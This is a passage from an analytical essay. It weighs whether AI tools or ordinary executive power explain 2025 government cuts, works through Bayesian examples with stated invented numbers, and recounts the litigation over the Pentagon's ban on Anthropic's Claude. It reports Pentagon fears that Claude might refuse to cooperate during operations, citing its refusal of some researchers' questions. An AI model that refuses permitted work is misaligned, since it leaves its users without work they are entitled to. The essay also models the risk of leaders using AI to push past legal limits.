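Offices that relied on Claude lost it suddenly, so an analyst could compare how many claims such an office decided, or how many documents it reviewed, in February and in March. If output fell and then recovered when the office found a substitute, that would be good evidence that Claude had been adding to it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, though the agencies have the figures and the court record contains some of their internal messages about removing Claude.

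The results could still be misread. Agencies had ChatGPT and other models, so steady output might show only that Claude was replaceable. ICE's street arrests also fell that winter after the killings in Minneapolis, and someone could mistakenly attribute that drop to the firewall at Homeland Security. There is no public evidence that ICE's main enforcement tools ran on Claude.

The agencies being examined hold most of the data needed for all these tests. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether GAO and the inspectors general are equipped to oversee the government's use of AI, and how judges can be confident that they have accurate information about it. The record so far isn't encouraging. In the humanities case, the use of ChatGPT emerged only after the judge ordered a second search, and press accounts of the VA review include no finding about the AI tool.

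### Do the tools' mistakes settle anything?

People on both sides cite mistakes like the $35,000 contract that the VA's model valued at $34 million and the Roman law project that ChatGPT linked to diversity.

Those who think AI was a label for cuts already decided take such mistakes as a sign that nobody depended on the answers. An official who needed a model to find waste would have tested it first on a few contracts he already knew, but one who planned to cut regardless had no reason to test it.

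The other side replies that accuracy matters only to an official who wants to cut the right things. An official who wants to cut a lot needs a long list, and a wrong entry hurts the people who lose their money, not the official. Salvaggio argued that an official who wants an excuse needs even less than that.

Both arguments are reasonable, and together they imply that mistakes were likely whichever reading is true. Newcomers who hurriedly use a general-purpose model on documents they don't understand will get things wrong whether the model determines the cuts or plays only a superficial part in them. The mistakes matter a great deal to the people they hurt and are evidence of carelessness, but they are poor evidence about what would have happened without AI.

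A more useful test is how officials responded when somebody pointed out a mistake. If they had relied on the tool's judgment, correcting it should have changed their decision. McDonald told DOGE that many of the humanities grants were harmless, and Fox and Cavanaugh cancelled them anyway. That counts against the idea that they depended on ChatGPT to find the right grants, but it is consistent with their wanting an excuse, since people who want an excuse ignore corrections.

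### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly one reading is true and that both look equally likely at the start. We then learn that a similar agency made cuts just as fast without AI, and that the tool made crude errors. The probabilities below are invented.

| Evidence | Probability on the ordinary-power reading | Probability on the AI-driven reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
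| A similar agency cut as fast without AI | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| The tool made crude errors | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |

Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by each ratio, provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent once one assumes either reading:

1 × (0.8 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 2.6

The odds become about 2.6 to 1 for ordinary power, which is a probability of 72 percent.

The comparison between agencies would by itself have raised the probability of the ordinary-power reading from 50 to 67 percent, while the errors alone would have raised it only to 56 percent. If the ordinary-power reading is true, the errors are more likely than the comparison result (0.9 against 0.8). But the errors are also quite likely on the other reading, and how far a finding shifts the probability depends only on the ratio of its likelihoods on the two readings.

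If the similar agency had cut more slowly without AI, that result would have had a likelihood of 0.2 on the ordinary-power reading and 0.6 on the AI-driven one. The probability of the ordinary-power reading would then have been 30 percent, even with the crude errors. The chance of no crude errors is 0.1 on the ordinary-power reading and 0.3 on the AI-driven one. If the tool had made none, and the similar agency had still cut as fast without AI, the probability of the ordinary-power reading would have been 40 percent. With these numbers, the crude errors are only weak evidence for the ordinary-power reading, and their absence would have been much stronger evidence for the AI-driven one.

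Independence matters because errors are easy to collect. Someone who read about ten errors and multiplied the odds by 1.29 for each would reach about 12 to 1, or more than 90 percent, from evidence that barely favors either side. But errors made by the same hurried staff, using similar tools under similar deadlines, have causes in common. After the first few, further errors are to be expected under either reading.

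A defender of the AI-driven reading could also dispute the 0.4, arguing that AI may have been decisive in finding people to arrest but irrelevant to cancelling contracts. Finding an agency that cancelled contracts quickly without AI would then be nearly as likely on one reading as on the other. Raising the 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the final figure for ordinary power from 72 to about 60 percent. The comparison is weaker the less the agencies' work resembles the kind of power in dispute, so comparing contract offices provides almost no evidence about face scanning.

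### What does 2025 imply about future risk?

Even if ordinary power explains nearly all of 2025, the year could still affect a forecast of whether a future leader will use AI to take power. The events could be evidence that leaders are more willing to bypass checks than the forecaster had assumed, and they could leave those checks weaker by the time stronger AI arrives.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the second possibility. They write that AI is coming to the executive branch at a time of "significant constitutional turmoil", and that they are less than fully confident the country can handle an AI-driven expansion of executive power. A more assertive Congress and wider reforms would make them more optimistic.

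Another invented calculation shows why politics alone can raise the estimate. In 2024, a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that the United States will, within some period, get a president determined to push past legal limits. Such a president would succeed 30 percent of the time with very capable AI and 10 percent of the time without it.

| | Determined president | Success with AI | Success without AI | Added by AI |
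|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 20% | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| After 2025 | 40% | 12% | 4% | 8 points |

In the second row, the forecaster doubles the first number because of the events of 2025. Because the two causes multiply, the part of the risk that AI adds also doubles, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. AI is more dangerous when someone is determined to misuse it, so anything that makes such a person more likely also makes AI riskier.

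Skeptics can reasonably object that this counts political risk twice. Four of the 12 percentage points would be there without AI and belong in any forecast of democratic decline, so adding the full 12 to such a forecast counts those four again. The forecaster may also have read Project 2025 and already expected something like the events of 2025, and only events the forecaster did not expect should change the estimate.

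The weakened checks are even easier to count twice. The 30 percent already applies to a president determined to push past legal limits, who would be expected to dismiss inspectors general. A forecaster who doubles the first number because Trump dismissed them, and then raises the 30 percent because they are gone, is counting the same dismissals both as a sign of determination and as the removal of an obstacle.

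Careful accounting would shrink the increase but probably not eliminate it. Some changes will outlast the people who made them. For example, the Supreme Court's ruling on commissioners gives later presidents a power that a forecaster in 2024 could not have assumed they would have. But Congress rejected most of the deepest spending cuts, and courts granted at least temporary relief in many cases. If those checks held better than the forecaster had expected, the 30 percent should be lower.

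### The attempt to ban Anthropic

The dispute that led to the ban on Claude is a later test of whether the executive treats control of AI as a source of power. If officials saw AI only as a label, they should have cared little about how a supplier let them use it.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

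Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them until the evening of February 27 to agree. If they refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered the ban, with a phase-out of up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

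The administration says that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. The department also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and get people killed. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

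Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to particular military operations, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements.

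On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, but found that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for criticism, that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had exceeded the law he cited. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, and officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had suggested days earlier that Anthropic might be essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government later discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic lost its separation of powers claim and some claims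 against individual agencies.

The exclusion continued after the ruling. A week later, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the second law was still in force because the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend it, citing an active military conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

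On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law behind the second designation covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks could qualify as manipulation even without a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

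Both cases remain open. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, pointing out that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the legally required review, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because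 the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government's appeal of Lin's earlier, temporary order was still open at the Ninth Circuit in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The two courts disagree about the government's motive. If Lin is right, officials mainly wanted to make an example of a critic, much as Trump had gone after law firms and news organizations, and Anthropic's product hardly mattered. If the D.C. Circuit is right, they were fighting over who decides what an AI system may do. The ruling for the government therefore better supports the idea that the executive treats control of AI as a source of power.

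Other evidence supports the same reading. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI supplier, and he was willing to give up a tool he admired rather than accept limits on it. In June the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models for a few weeks, saying that users might get around the models' safeguards.

A more ordinary explanation for some of this is that a military would object to any supplier that reserved the right to restrict how a weapon was used. Trump said "we don't need" Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, which suggests that neither thought power depended on Claude in particular. The dispute was also mostly about military uses. Domestic surveillance would matter more to a president's power at home, but the Pentagon denied wanting it.

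Even if officials saw AI as a source of power in early 2026, they could have come to that view after the cuts and arrests of 2025. They also used conventional means against Anthropic, namely presidential orders, contracts and procurement law. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the executive will have gained a legal power that applies well beyond AI. On the National Law Review's reading, the government could treat a software company as a supply chain risk merely because the company can cut off customers who don't pay.
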